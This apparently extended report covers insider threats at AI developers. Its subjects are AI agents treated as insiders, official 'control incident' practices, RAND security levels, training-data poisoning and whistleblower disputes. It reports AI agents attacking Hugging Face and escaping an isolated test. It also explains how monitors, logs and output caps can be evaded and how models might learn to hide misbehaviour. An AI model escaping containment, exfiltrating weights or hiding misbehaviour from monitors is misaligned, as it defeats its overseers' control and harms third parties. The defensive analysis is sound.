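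The rules that protect the US government against insiders mostly refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover AI models. Apollo worries that this gap could make a model more dangerous than a human employee, who at least has to pass vetting. It wants agencies to test models in conditions like those of their intended job, monitor them continuously, and add controls that limit the harm a model can do if it gets past both.

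Apollo is right about access, because a developer deciding an agent's permissions should ask the questions it would ask about a new employee nobody knows well. But Apollo overstates the similarity when it calls the two risks "functionally indistinguishable".

Prosecution deters many human insiders but not AI agents. Investigators can trace a person's money, travel and messages to a foreign official, as they did with Alfozan, but an agent has no bank account to examine. However, a developer can read much of an agent's reasoning, rerun the agent in the same situation and switch it off, none of which is possible with a human engineer.

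AI agents can also misbehave in large numbers at once. Ding and Alfozan each seem to have worked largely alone, while hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face within days. If one copy of a model misbehaves, the others may too, because they have the same weights, so pausing every copy is a reasonable precaution.

Apollo's evidence also has a weakness, because most of the misbehaviour it lists comes from experiments that researchers designed to provoke it. Apollo accepts that models won't necessarily act this way in real use. The attack on Hugging Face is stronger evidence because it harmed a real company that had no part in the test. Even so, OpenAI had asked the agents involved to attack computers, which is unlike most of the work an office or headquarters would give them.

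### The official definition

The US government has created a separate category for incidents like this. On 16 October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. Their document uses "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's term for advanced AI in general, whether or not it exceeds human ability.

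According to a law firm's summary in The National Law Review, an "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits, controls or security measures their operator has set. A "near-miss" stops short of this but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The attack on Hugging Face was both a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target, and a control incident, in which an AI system is the source of the problem.

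An agent can cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by contacting outsiders, making a payment or moving machinery without approval.

The practices themselves cover five stages:

- **Prepare.** Developers should give agents no more access than they need, send their network traffic through a monitored gateway and expect them to find and exploit mistakes frequently. They should take particular care to stop agents from copying model weights or running where nobody can monitor them.
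- **Detect.** Monitors should follow agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and agents should not be able to reach the monitors or the logs. "Canaries", a kind of tripwire, can reveal an agent that has left its permitted area.
- **Respond.** The developer should stop the agents involved, pause similar ones and preserve the evidence. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them.
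- **Recover.** Before restarting, the developer should check that its new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.
- **Report.** Anyone whose systems the agents compromised should hear about it, even if they were not the final target. Developers should also volunteer information about incidents and near-misses to the government.

The advice on recovery includes a precaution with no real equivalent for human staff. If an incident happens during training, the developer has to avoid teaching the model to hide its misbehaviour. Simply penalising what the monitors noticed could teach it this, because a model that hid the same behaviour would escape the penalty.

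Compliance is voluntary, though the law firm expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably. Under them, a developer is supposed to start or resume a run only when its leadership is satisfied with the risk, which is little protection if the leadership is reckless.

The word "uninstructed" separates control incidents from much of the insider threat. If an attacker has tricked an agent with a malicious message or planted a backdoor in it, the agencies treat its actions as instructed and do not classify the event primarily as a control incident. This makes sense for assigning blame, because a model with a backdoor is more like a weapon an insider built than an insider, and investigators should look for the person who planted the backdoor.

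But investigators may not know which they are dealing with. Suppose Halden's agents break into a supplier's network, and the logs contain no instruction to do so. The model may have misunderstood its task or developed a goal nobody intended, or it may have a secret loyalty that an employee trained into it months earlier. The logs could look the same in all three cases. If an employee is responsible but Halden assumes it has a control incident, it will repair the model and its monitoring while the employee keeps their job and access to the training data.

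## Which security measures work against insiders?

Ordinary computer security keeps strangers out, but an insider already has a password and a badge. A developer therefore has to limit what one trusted person can do alone, and notice when someone misuses the access they need for their job. The usual starting point is *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies.

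### RAND's five Security Levels

RAND defines each security level by the strongest attacker a company could probably stop, then lists the measures the company would need. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Main additions against insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Staff get only the access their role needs, and a log records who opens the weights |
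| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Caps on access, two-person approval, background checks, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in a routine operation | Hardware limits on output, better-protected logs, checks like those on nuclear staff |
| SL5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | An isolated network on which nobody works alone |

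SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks for a company at that level. SL3 is the first level that does, but RAND assumes those insiders have plenty of access and few other resources. An employee who works for a foreign intelligence service can have both access and resources. SL4 is meant to protect against routine state operations, which RAND describes as 100 specialists working for a year with a budget of up to $10 million, so a company that expects foreign recruits among its staff probably needs at least SL4.

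The higher levels also assume that some defences will fail. At SL3, a company keeps two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other fails. It keeps four layers at SL4 and eight at SL5.

RAND designed its security levels to prevent the theft of model weights. They don't directly address sabotage, subversion or the loss of algorithmic secrets, though some of the measures help against those too. RAND also based the levels on expert judgement rather than tests. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

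### Fewer people with access

Under SL3, at most 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output. At most 50 may work on the weights directly in an isolated network, and at most 20 may make copies. Some experts insisted on a limit in the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

To see how much it helps to give fewer people access, suppose that each year an adversary has a 0.1 percent chance of compromising each person with access, independently of the others. With *n* people, the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − 0.999^*n*. The chance of at least two is that figure minus the chance of exactly one, which is *n* × 0.001 × 0.999^(*n*−1).

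| People with access | At least one compromised | At least two compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.46% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.019% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.0045% |

If each person with access has a 0.1 percent chance of being compromised in a given year, cutting the group from 100 people to 10 makes one compromise about ten times less likely and two about a hundred times less likely. The 0.1 percent is an invented figure, since nobody knows the real one. Over five years, the chance of at least one compromise in a group of 100 grows to 39 percent.

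Restricting access to a smaller group does not restrain a disloyal person who is already in it. Sabotage may even be easier for that person, because fewer colleagues understand the work well enough to notice something odd. An employee who writes post-training data can also subvert a model without opening the weights, so limiting access to the weights does not prevent this.

### The two-person rule

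A two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to approve a sensitive action. If an attacker needs two compromised people instead of one, the risk in a group of 100 falls from 9.5 percent to 0.46 percent.

At SL3, the two-person rule covers changes to sensitive code. Copying the full weights also requires approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. Software must enforce both requirements, because a saboteur could also use any emergency override given to engineers. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that controls access to the weights take effect. Without the delay, someone who had taken over two employees' laptops could propose and approve a change overnight.

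Banerjee and Aarne want the same rule to cover changes to training data, updates to the filters that screen the data, and the release of a new model. An insider could subvert a model at any of these points, so the extension matters at least as much to an army as the original rule.

The calculation assumes that people become disloyal independently, but one insider may recruit another. If a compromised employee has a 10 percent chance of recruiting a colleague, the chance of at least two compromised people in a group of 100 rises from 0.46 percent to about 1.4 percent. In a group of 10, it rises from 0.0045 percent to about 0.10 percent, more than 20 times the original figure. The rule still cuts the risk in the small group by a factor of ten, but what remains comes mostly from recruitment.

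RAND explains why insiders are easier to recruit than many people assume. A recruiter can hide that they work for a foreign state. If an employee thinks AI is advancing too fast, the recruiter might pose as a campaigner with a plan to slow it down. Another employee might agree to copy one harmless file, then learn that the recruiter will report them unless they copy more. An employee who has already been recruited can tell the recruiter which colleagues are unhappy and why.

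The second person can also be honest but careless. One of Ding's colleagues at Google scanned Ding's badge while Ding was in China, and many engineers approve a friend's code after a quick glance. If an AI agent writes a change and a copy of the same model approves it, both share any flaw or secret loyalty the model has, so a developer should not count the copy as a second person.

### Hardware that keeps the weights in

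Most staff need to use a model but don't need to read its weights. Under SL3, researchers therefore work through software that lets them send the model text or train it further, but not open the weights. For researchers who need more freedom, RAND suggests a server that accepts any code but returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour.

A thief might need less than the full two terabytes of a trillion-weight model. Rough copies that store each weight in four bits still perform decently, and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the full size. At 400 kilobytes an hour, even a 200-gigabyte copy would take about 57 years to leak.

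RAND also describes a looser version that lets each approved researcher take out one gigabyte a month. One thief would then need almost 17 years to remove 200 gigabytes, but a hacker or a group of AI agents controlling 50 such accounts would need only four months. A company that uses quotas therefore has to limit the number of accounts, as RAND recommends, and watch their combined output.

At SL4, hardware enforces the limit on data transfer instead of software, for example through cables that physically cannot carry much data. SL4 also includes confidential computing, in which a sealed part of the chip that even an administrator cannot look inside decrypts the weights and runs only code the company has checked in advance. At SL5, the weights could sit in a tamper-proof module that has no way to output them. When RAND wrote its report, it knew of no working example of such a module, and confidential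 computing on AI chips was not ready for routine use. *AI Security Priorities* still ranks both among the field's ten most important jobs in 2026, which suggests neither is finished.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and badly hamper legitimate work. The critics have a point about research into how models work, since RAND acknowledges that popular debugging and interpretability tools need full access to the weights. A developer that blocked these tools would make backdoors harder to find.

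Security measures that keep model weights from leaving a developer's systems also don't prevent sabotage, because an insider can ruin a model, or make it loyal to someone else, without removing it.

### Why algorithmic secrets are harder to protect

The server that would take 57 years to let a stolen model through would let out a page of notes, about four kilobytes, in 36 seconds. An employee could also memorize the notes.

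Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend RAND's security levels to algorithmic secrets. A company cannot confine these secrets to a few servers, because engineers have to know a training method to apply it. Even the most valuable secrets can be brief. The idea behind the transformer, the network design that most language models use, is short enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

The main defence is compartments, which are bodies of information that only named people may see. Halden might let one team know how it selects training data and another know how it rewards good answers, so that a spy in either team could steal only half the recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the walls stronger at each level:

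- **Level 2:** Teams informally share sensitive work only with people who need it.
- **Level 3:** Each compartment has a list of members, a code name and its own confidentiality agreement, and the company's systems enforce the list.
- **Level 4:** Encryption and the computers' operating systems separate the compartments, so that an administrator in one cannot read files in another.
- **Level 5:** Nobody belongs to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and each compartment buys its equipment separately.

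Compartments are probably the best protection against a planted spy, because they work even if nobody identifies the person. But AI research often advances when someone combines ideas from different areas, and compartments make that harder. Coding assistants can also undo compartments, since an internal AI tool that can search the whole codebase may reveal secrets to users who have no right to see them. To prevent this, a company would have to give the tool the same access restrictions as its user.

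Banerjee and Aarne recommend splitting up the teams that build data filters, but they point out another drawback, which is that the few people who understand the whole system gain power over it. Splitting the teams is a bad choice if one of those people is the threat.

Companies also use canary traps and compulsory holidays, which can expose a leak of secrets only after it has started. In a canary trap, each suspect receives a slightly different false detail, and the version that turns up outside identifies the leaker. During a compulsory holiday, a colleague does the absent person's job and may notice something strange.

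### Logs that nobody can edit

An access log is much less useful if an insider can delete entries. At SL2, a company records sensitive actions in a system that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones. At SL4, it sends the log to a separate network through a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction, so even an engineer with full control of the main network cannot alter the record.

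Someone also has to read the log. Google was able to reconstruct Ding's early uploads, but only after he had resigned. At SL3, staff check a sample of activity by hand, and software checks for anomalies such as a sudden jump in traffic. At SL4, software raises an alarm about any activity that isn't on a short list of normal activities.

This should catch a clumsy thief or an AI agent that strays from its task. It is weaker against a patient employee whose theft looks like ordinary work, and it does not help when an employee passes on secrets in conversation outside the office. SL3 also includes honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights that no employee has a reason to open. RAND acknowledges that many experts consider them ineffective.

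Even an unread log has some value as a deterrent. RAND wants staff to know that the company monitors every interaction with the weights, because people are less likely to attempt a theft if they expect investigators to trace it.

### Records of training data and code

A developer can use a hash to check whether a file has changed, which logs of who opened it don't show. A hash is a short code computed from the file's contents, and it comes out differently if anyone alters even one character. RAND recommends keeping a read-only master copy of all security software and frequently comparing the working copies with it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest similar checks on finished models, so that nobody can replace the approved weights with an altered version without being noticed.

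They would also have developers keep the following records of training data:

- where each item came from and when the company collected it
- which model wrote it, if it is synthetic
- every filter and change that the company applied to it

The data would be kept in write-once storage, with copies in several places. If Halden discovered a backdoor in its model, investigators could use these records to find out who added the suspicious examples and which other models were trained on them.

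Recording the training run itself is much harder. The weights change at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. A full history would need a snapshot of each step, and for a two-terabyte model trained for 100,000 steps, the weights alone would fill 200 petabytes. Auditors also can't verify the run just by repeating it, because training on many chips doesn't give exactly the same result twice. A small discrepancy could come from sabotage or from normal variation between runs.

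The records also don't show whether the data are malicious. If an employee whose job is to write training examples writes malicious ones, the log will contain an accurate entry showing that an authorised person added them. The developer has to rely on filters to catch those examples, and filters miss some. If 250 malicious documents are enough to plant a backdoor and a filter catches 99 percent of them, an attacker has to submit 25,000. That is feasible on the public web but would be conspicuous in a small private dataset. Filters may therefore be more useful against insiders than against outsiders, provided that nobody can add data after the filter has run.

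An insider may also weaken the filter itself. Banerjee and Aarne propose testing filters with known malicious samples, and investigating if any get through.

### Vetting and continuing checks

At SL3 a company runs background checks on everyone it hires and screens people with access to the weights or other sensitive systems every six months. At SL4 the people with direct access go through a program like the US Personnel Reliability Program, which covers military staff who work with nuclear weapons.

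Vetting can expose a false identity, a criminal record or large debts, but governments have had little success in predicting betrayal. Ana Montes, whose recruiters exploited her opposition to American policy in Central America, spied for Cuba from inside US intelligence for well over a decade. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, claimed he did it purely for money. Some intelligence services also train people before they apply for a sensitive job, so the background check finds a strong candidate with a clean past.

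Screening employees for spies is difficult partly because spies are rare, so even a fairly accurate test flags mostly honest people. Suppose Halden has 1,000 employees, one of whom is a spy, and a test that detects 80 percent of spies and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest people. The test will flag about 50 honest employees and probably the spy, so each person flagged has less than a 2 percent chance of being the spy. Halden could reasonably take a second look at everyone flagged, but it would be foolish to dismiss them based on the test alone.

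The evidence for continuing checks is somewhat better. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of removing sensitive material between 1985 and 2017. In almost 40 percent of the cases, someone had noticed worrying behaviour, or a change in behaviour, before the arrest, which is a good reason to make reporting easy. But in most cases nobody recorded a warning sign, and the study covers only people who got caught. Many honest employees also drink too much or get divorced, and a study of convicts can't measure how often such signs are false alarms.

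Supervisors in the nuclear programme keep assessing their staff, in case a reliable person has become unreliable, and can take someone off sensitive duty. It is hard to say how many betrayals this has prevented, because nobody knows what the people removed would have done with their access. Some companies use integrity tests, in which they secretly give employees a chance to misbehave. RAND considers it unclear how well these tests predict misconduct, but says that some kinds deter it.

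Vetting also misses honest people under threat. A foreign state can arrest an employee's relatives, and no one could have predicted it from the employee's own past. SL5 therefore includes bodyguards and counterintelligence support for people who handle sensitive material.

### What the companies do now

The big American developers have strengthened their defences, though most of the details come from anonymous sources. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation that relied on a person familiar with each company's plans.

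OpenAI has hired people from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. The company has installed turnstiles and tented spaces in its offices, and keeps visitor meeting rooms separate from private ones. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff for "internal risk" roles that involve monitoring its own employees, and says it has strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

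Anthropic also described the threat in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it listed its shares in November 2026. It wrote that people using false identities had already tried to get jobs at the company and that it expected more attempts. It added that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. Companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk in such filings, but Anthropic reported that some attempts had already happened, and a company would be unwise to invent them.

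Google's current defences are harder to judge from outside, because the Ding case shows only what the company's monitoring missed in 2022 and 2023.

The reported measures mostly resemble SL3. Vetting, insider-risk monitoring and closed areas are all SL3 measures, and Meta's building is a physical compartment. But a company could have all of them and still fall short of SL3, which also depends on how many people can copy the weights and how much data can leave the servers. Developers rarely publish these numbers.

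The defences may also work less well than they sound. SL3 includes a careful search for unauthorised devices about once a month. OpenAI found the recorder in its conference room during a check, but perhaps after most of the alleged recording was done. A search catches a device that someone leaves behind, but is less likely to catch one an employee carries in and out on the same day. In July, OpenAI's agents also broke out of a test that was supposed to isolate them.

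SL4 looks further away. It requires a security team of about 100 people, at least ten of them with direct experience of state hackers, and the team must have a veto over products and working practices. Hiring from the CIA and FBI may help with the experience. The Financial Times's account, as Constantin reports it, gives no sign that any of these teams can stop a product launch. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible for anyone to achieve, and the unfinished hardware is a good reason to think it still is.

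### The cost in speed

The strongest argument against strict security is that it slows research. Researchers share ideas freely, move between projects and run experiments on short notice, and nearly every measure against insiders makes one of these harder. Banerjee and Aarne, who favour many of these measures, accept that lost productivity discourages companies from adopting them.

Good estimates of the loss are hard to find. RAND's closest figure is for staffing. At SL3, the security team should have at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company's headcount, whichever is larger, which would mean 150 people in a company of 3,000. This leaves out the time everyone else spends waiting for approvals. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the burden of protecting secrets qualitatively, as minimal at the first two levels, noticeable at the third, and likely to change how the whole organisation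 works at the fourth and fifth.

A rough calculation suggests how much delay is worth accepting to restrict access. Suppose every compromised insider at Halden causes a six-month setback. Cutting access from 100 people to 10 lowers the yearly risk from 9.5 to 1.0 percent, which saves about half a month a year on average. If the cut slows research by more than about 4 percent, it loses more time than it saves, so a company that cares only about its own speed might sensibly refuse it.

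But the calculation leaves out most of the harm, which comes from what an enemy does with stolen weights or what happens to an army that relies on a subverted model. That harm falls largely on other people, so a developer deciding for itself is likely to choose too little security. The calculation also treats the cut as all or nothing. RAND argues that well-designed interfaces can preserve much of the researchers' freedom while keeping the weights out of reach, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a company can protect its weights more strictly than its secrets.

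The objection is much more persuasive for secrets. At level 4, employees would have to report relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and comply with a social media policy. At level 5, they might live on site. Experts with a background in intelligence mostly considered the physical protections at these levels essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. AI researchers are among the most sought-after employees, and many would presumably rather work for a rival than live on site.

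If strict rules drive researchers to leave, the company would have a security problem as well as a loss of talent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list former employees among the leaks that even the least capable attackers can exploit. If a dozen researchers move to competitors, the company may lose more secrets through them than it would have lost to a spy.

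## How can a developer tell a saboteur from a whistleblower?

Suppose two employees at Halden, the invented developer, download the same safety-test results on the same evening. Both have criticised the chief executive, and both send encrypted messages to someone outside the company. One is a whistleblower who thinks Halden has hidden a dangerous failure and is preparing a report for a regulator. The other works for the state of Varn. Monitoring software that looks for unusual downloads, outside contacts and unhappy staff will flag both or neither. Secrecy doesn't distinguish them either, because a whistleblower who expects to lose her job has almost as much reason to hide her actions as a spy does.

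Actual sabotage is easier to recognise. A whistleblower may need to copy documents, but she has no reason to corrupt training data or delete snapshots of a model. An engineer who ruins a training run because he thinks the model is dangerous is a saboteur, however sincere he is. Spies and thieves are harder to tell from whistleblowers because they all take information. Four questions help:

| Question | Suggests a whistleblower | Suggests a spy or thief |
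|---|---|---|
| What did they disclose? | Evidence of a particular danger or offence, and little else | Weights, code or methods that a rival could use |
| To whom? | A regulator, legislator, board member or auditor | A foreign official, a competitor or a buyer |
| For what purpose? | To make someone fix the problem | Money, a better job or another state's benefit |
| Were lawful channels open? | They tried them, or had good reason to expect failure or reprisal | They had nothing to report |

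Investigators can often establish what someone disclosed and to whom, but they have to infer why. A recruiter who poses as a campaigner can also lead an honest employee to hand secrets to a foreign state. The question about channels is partly a test of the company, because if Halden gives employees no safe way to report a danger internally, it can't conclude much from an employee's decision to report it outside the company.

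### The dismissals at OpenAI

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026. The three safety researchers had urged the company to keep its models' written reasoning readable, so people could see what an AI agent was planning. A month before the dismissals, the news site The Information had claimed that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that revealed less of this reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak.

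The Wall Street Journal later described the investigation in an article that Hindustan Times carried under the title *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety non-profit Redwood Research. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies leaking anything.

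OpenAI first said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. On 9 October it said it had also found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described in an open letter. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI has not said publicly what the sensitive information was.

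The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say they never received a written explanation. Each describes a different one given in person:

- Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside investigator of the attack on Hugging Face. He was OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation, so "talking to METR was my job", he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
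- Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He says he had permission to discuss a proposal on readable reasoning with Greenblatt. The letter adds that he removed sensitive details before sharing such material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).
- Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it. OpenAI's spokeswoman said that the access itself was not the problem.

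The public evidence favors the researchers on two of the four questions. OpenAI had chosen METR as an investigator, and Balesni, at least, had raised his concerns with a senior executive and a board member. The dispute is about what the researchers disclosed, and only OpenAI claims to know. OpenAI may have a good reason not to say, since describing a leaked secret can confirm it, but that doesn't explain why it would not give the researchers the allegation in writing.

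The disappearing messages are weak evidence of guilt. Korbak calls them basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and OpenAI says the unapproved use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals. But employees can't use deleted messages to show their innocence, so an employee who talks to auditors is safer with a channel that keeps a record. It is also plausible that OpenAI merely botched the investigation after an exhausting summer, which Balesni has said part of him hopes is true, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

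OpenAI's staff had found the recorder in the executive conference room the day before the dismissals. The case against Alfozan, who denies the charge, looks different under the four questions. Prosecutors say he recorded dozens of meetings, whatever their subject, and nobody claims he was trying to report a danger.

### The disputes of 2024

In April 2024 OpenAI reportedly dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In 2023 he had warned colleagues that the Chinese authorities might obtain the company's technology, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026). He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh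 Patel that OpenAI had cited his security memo as a major reason for firing him. OpenAI denied that his warnings led to his departure. If he is right, OpenAI treated him as a security risk partly because he had reported weak security.

A month later, the argument extended to former employees. OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns.

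A non-disparagement agreement is a poor security measure because it forbids criticism that contains no secrets, and a spy would sign it without hesitation. A confidentiality agreement that covers particular technical information protects the company without forbidding such criticism.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell which account is true, and other employees may decide not to risk objecting.

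### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. Sayidali and colleagues summarise the threshold as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Reports of breaches of SB 53 also count. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a danger outside their own job may therefore have to rely on older laws, which mostly protect reports of illegal conduct.

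In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects workers who report breaches of EU law, and since August 2026 this has included breaches of the AI Act. Workers can go to the authorities without telling their employer first. They can usually go public only if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. The directive mainly helps staff who work in Europe, but the leading developers do most of their work in California.

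No US federal law is specific to AI whistleblowers. Federal employees can report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public even if nobody has broken the law, but most private-sector workers can't rely on that standard. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who foresaw that OpenAI's agents might break out of their test and warned the government. It is unclear whether the law would have protected that person. An older statute covers employees of defence contractors who report such a danger to Congress or the Pentagon, so it may protect staff at AI companies with military contracts.

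The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan bill in the US Congress from Senator Chuck Grassley, would extend the "substantial and specific" standard to AI companies. It would also protect people who report security lapses that could let a foreign entity steal AI technology, so a warning like Aschenbrenner's would probably qualify. Employees punished for such reports could get their jobs back with double back pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. Grassley tried to fast-track the bill in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

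Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace state frontier-safety laws with federal rules, according to a sponsor's office quoted by Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. It could weaken or remove the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53, depending on its final wording.

Secret material gets narrower treatment:

- **Trade secrets.** The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't cover a danger that is still legal. The EU directive permits the disclosure of trade secrets that a worker reasonably believes are necessary to reveal a breach.
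- **Classified information.** The EU directive leaves national secrecy laws in force. In the United States, staff with security clearances can take classified concerns to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but they can face prosecution for giving the same material to a journalist.

Developers increasingly invite private organisations such as METR to examine them, but neither SB 53 nor the trade-secrets immunity protects an employee who tells these auditors more than the developer permits.

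### Vetting by nationality

None of the four questions is about where an employee was born. Some people still see nationality as an obvious warning sign, because the states most interested in American AI recruit among their own citizens abroad and can threaten relatives at home. The main insider threats to AI companies listed in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) include employees whose authoritarian home countries pressure them into spying. Ding is a Chinese national, and Alzabarah and Alfozan are Saudis.

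A developer that avoided employing foreigners would lose many of its best researchers. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022 only 37 percent of top-tier AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in the United States, while 38 percent had earned it in China. People don't always earn their first degree in the country where they were born, but the foreign-born share is clearly large.

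American law also forbids most such vetting. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from rejecting or dismissing people because of their national origin, and immigration law bars much discrimination based on citizenship. Exceptions apply where the government imposes a security requirement. A developer can reserve classified work for people with clearances, who are nearly always citizens, and it may need a licence before it gives certain foreign nationals export-controlled technology. It can also ask every employee about foreign payments, second jobs and travel. Those questions would have been more relevant in Ding's case than his citizenship.

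The US Justice Department tried a country-based approach with its China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022 and aimed to stop economic espionage. In December 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases and more than 150 defendants, nearly 90 percent of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. In many others, prosecutors accused academics of failing to disclose ties to China. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, and a judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee.

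The initiative did have successes, including the conviction of Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer who tried to steal aircraft-engine technology. But investigators caught Xu by following his approaches to one engineer, and they didn't need to suspect everyone from China to do that. When the department ended the programme, it denied that bias had driven the prosecutions but accepted that grouping them under one country's name had created a harmful perception of bias. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023) and found that 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Driving these scientists away could defeat the programme's purpose, which was to stop knowledge from reaching China.

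These figures can't show how well nationality predicts theft, because investigators find more cases where they look harder. Even a strong link might not help much. Suppose 200 of Halden's 1,000 employees come from Varn, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of being an agent for Varn, ten times the chance for everyone else. Halden would expect 1.4 agents, one among the 200 and 0.4 among the other 800. If it dismissed all 200, it would lose about 199 honest people, and more than a quarter of the expected agents would remain. Varn would presumably then recruit from the remaining staff, much as Cuba recruited the American official Ana Montes.

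### Catching spies without silencing critics

Overzealous enforcement can make a company less secure, because security teams depend on staff who are willing to report what they see. Korbak says that his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear would be understandable whether or not the dismissals were fair.

An outside government office with cleared, technically able staff could receive reports that contain secrets. Halden could leave messages to that office unmonitored, as long as it capped their size so that nobody could send out the weights this way. A spy would gain nothing from a channel that leads only to the government. Aviation has a good precedent, because American pilots can report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports with the regulator that could punish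 them.

Such an office would also help when a company doesn't cooperate. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. If that is true, employees may be the state's best source of that information.

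Private auditors need clearer rules. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR except in listed categories, such as model architectures. Employees can follow such a rule without guessing, and a breach is easier to prove. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, which can talk to its researchers and examine code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But the assessors can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The three dismissed researchers think this makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things, though Apollo may disclose when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

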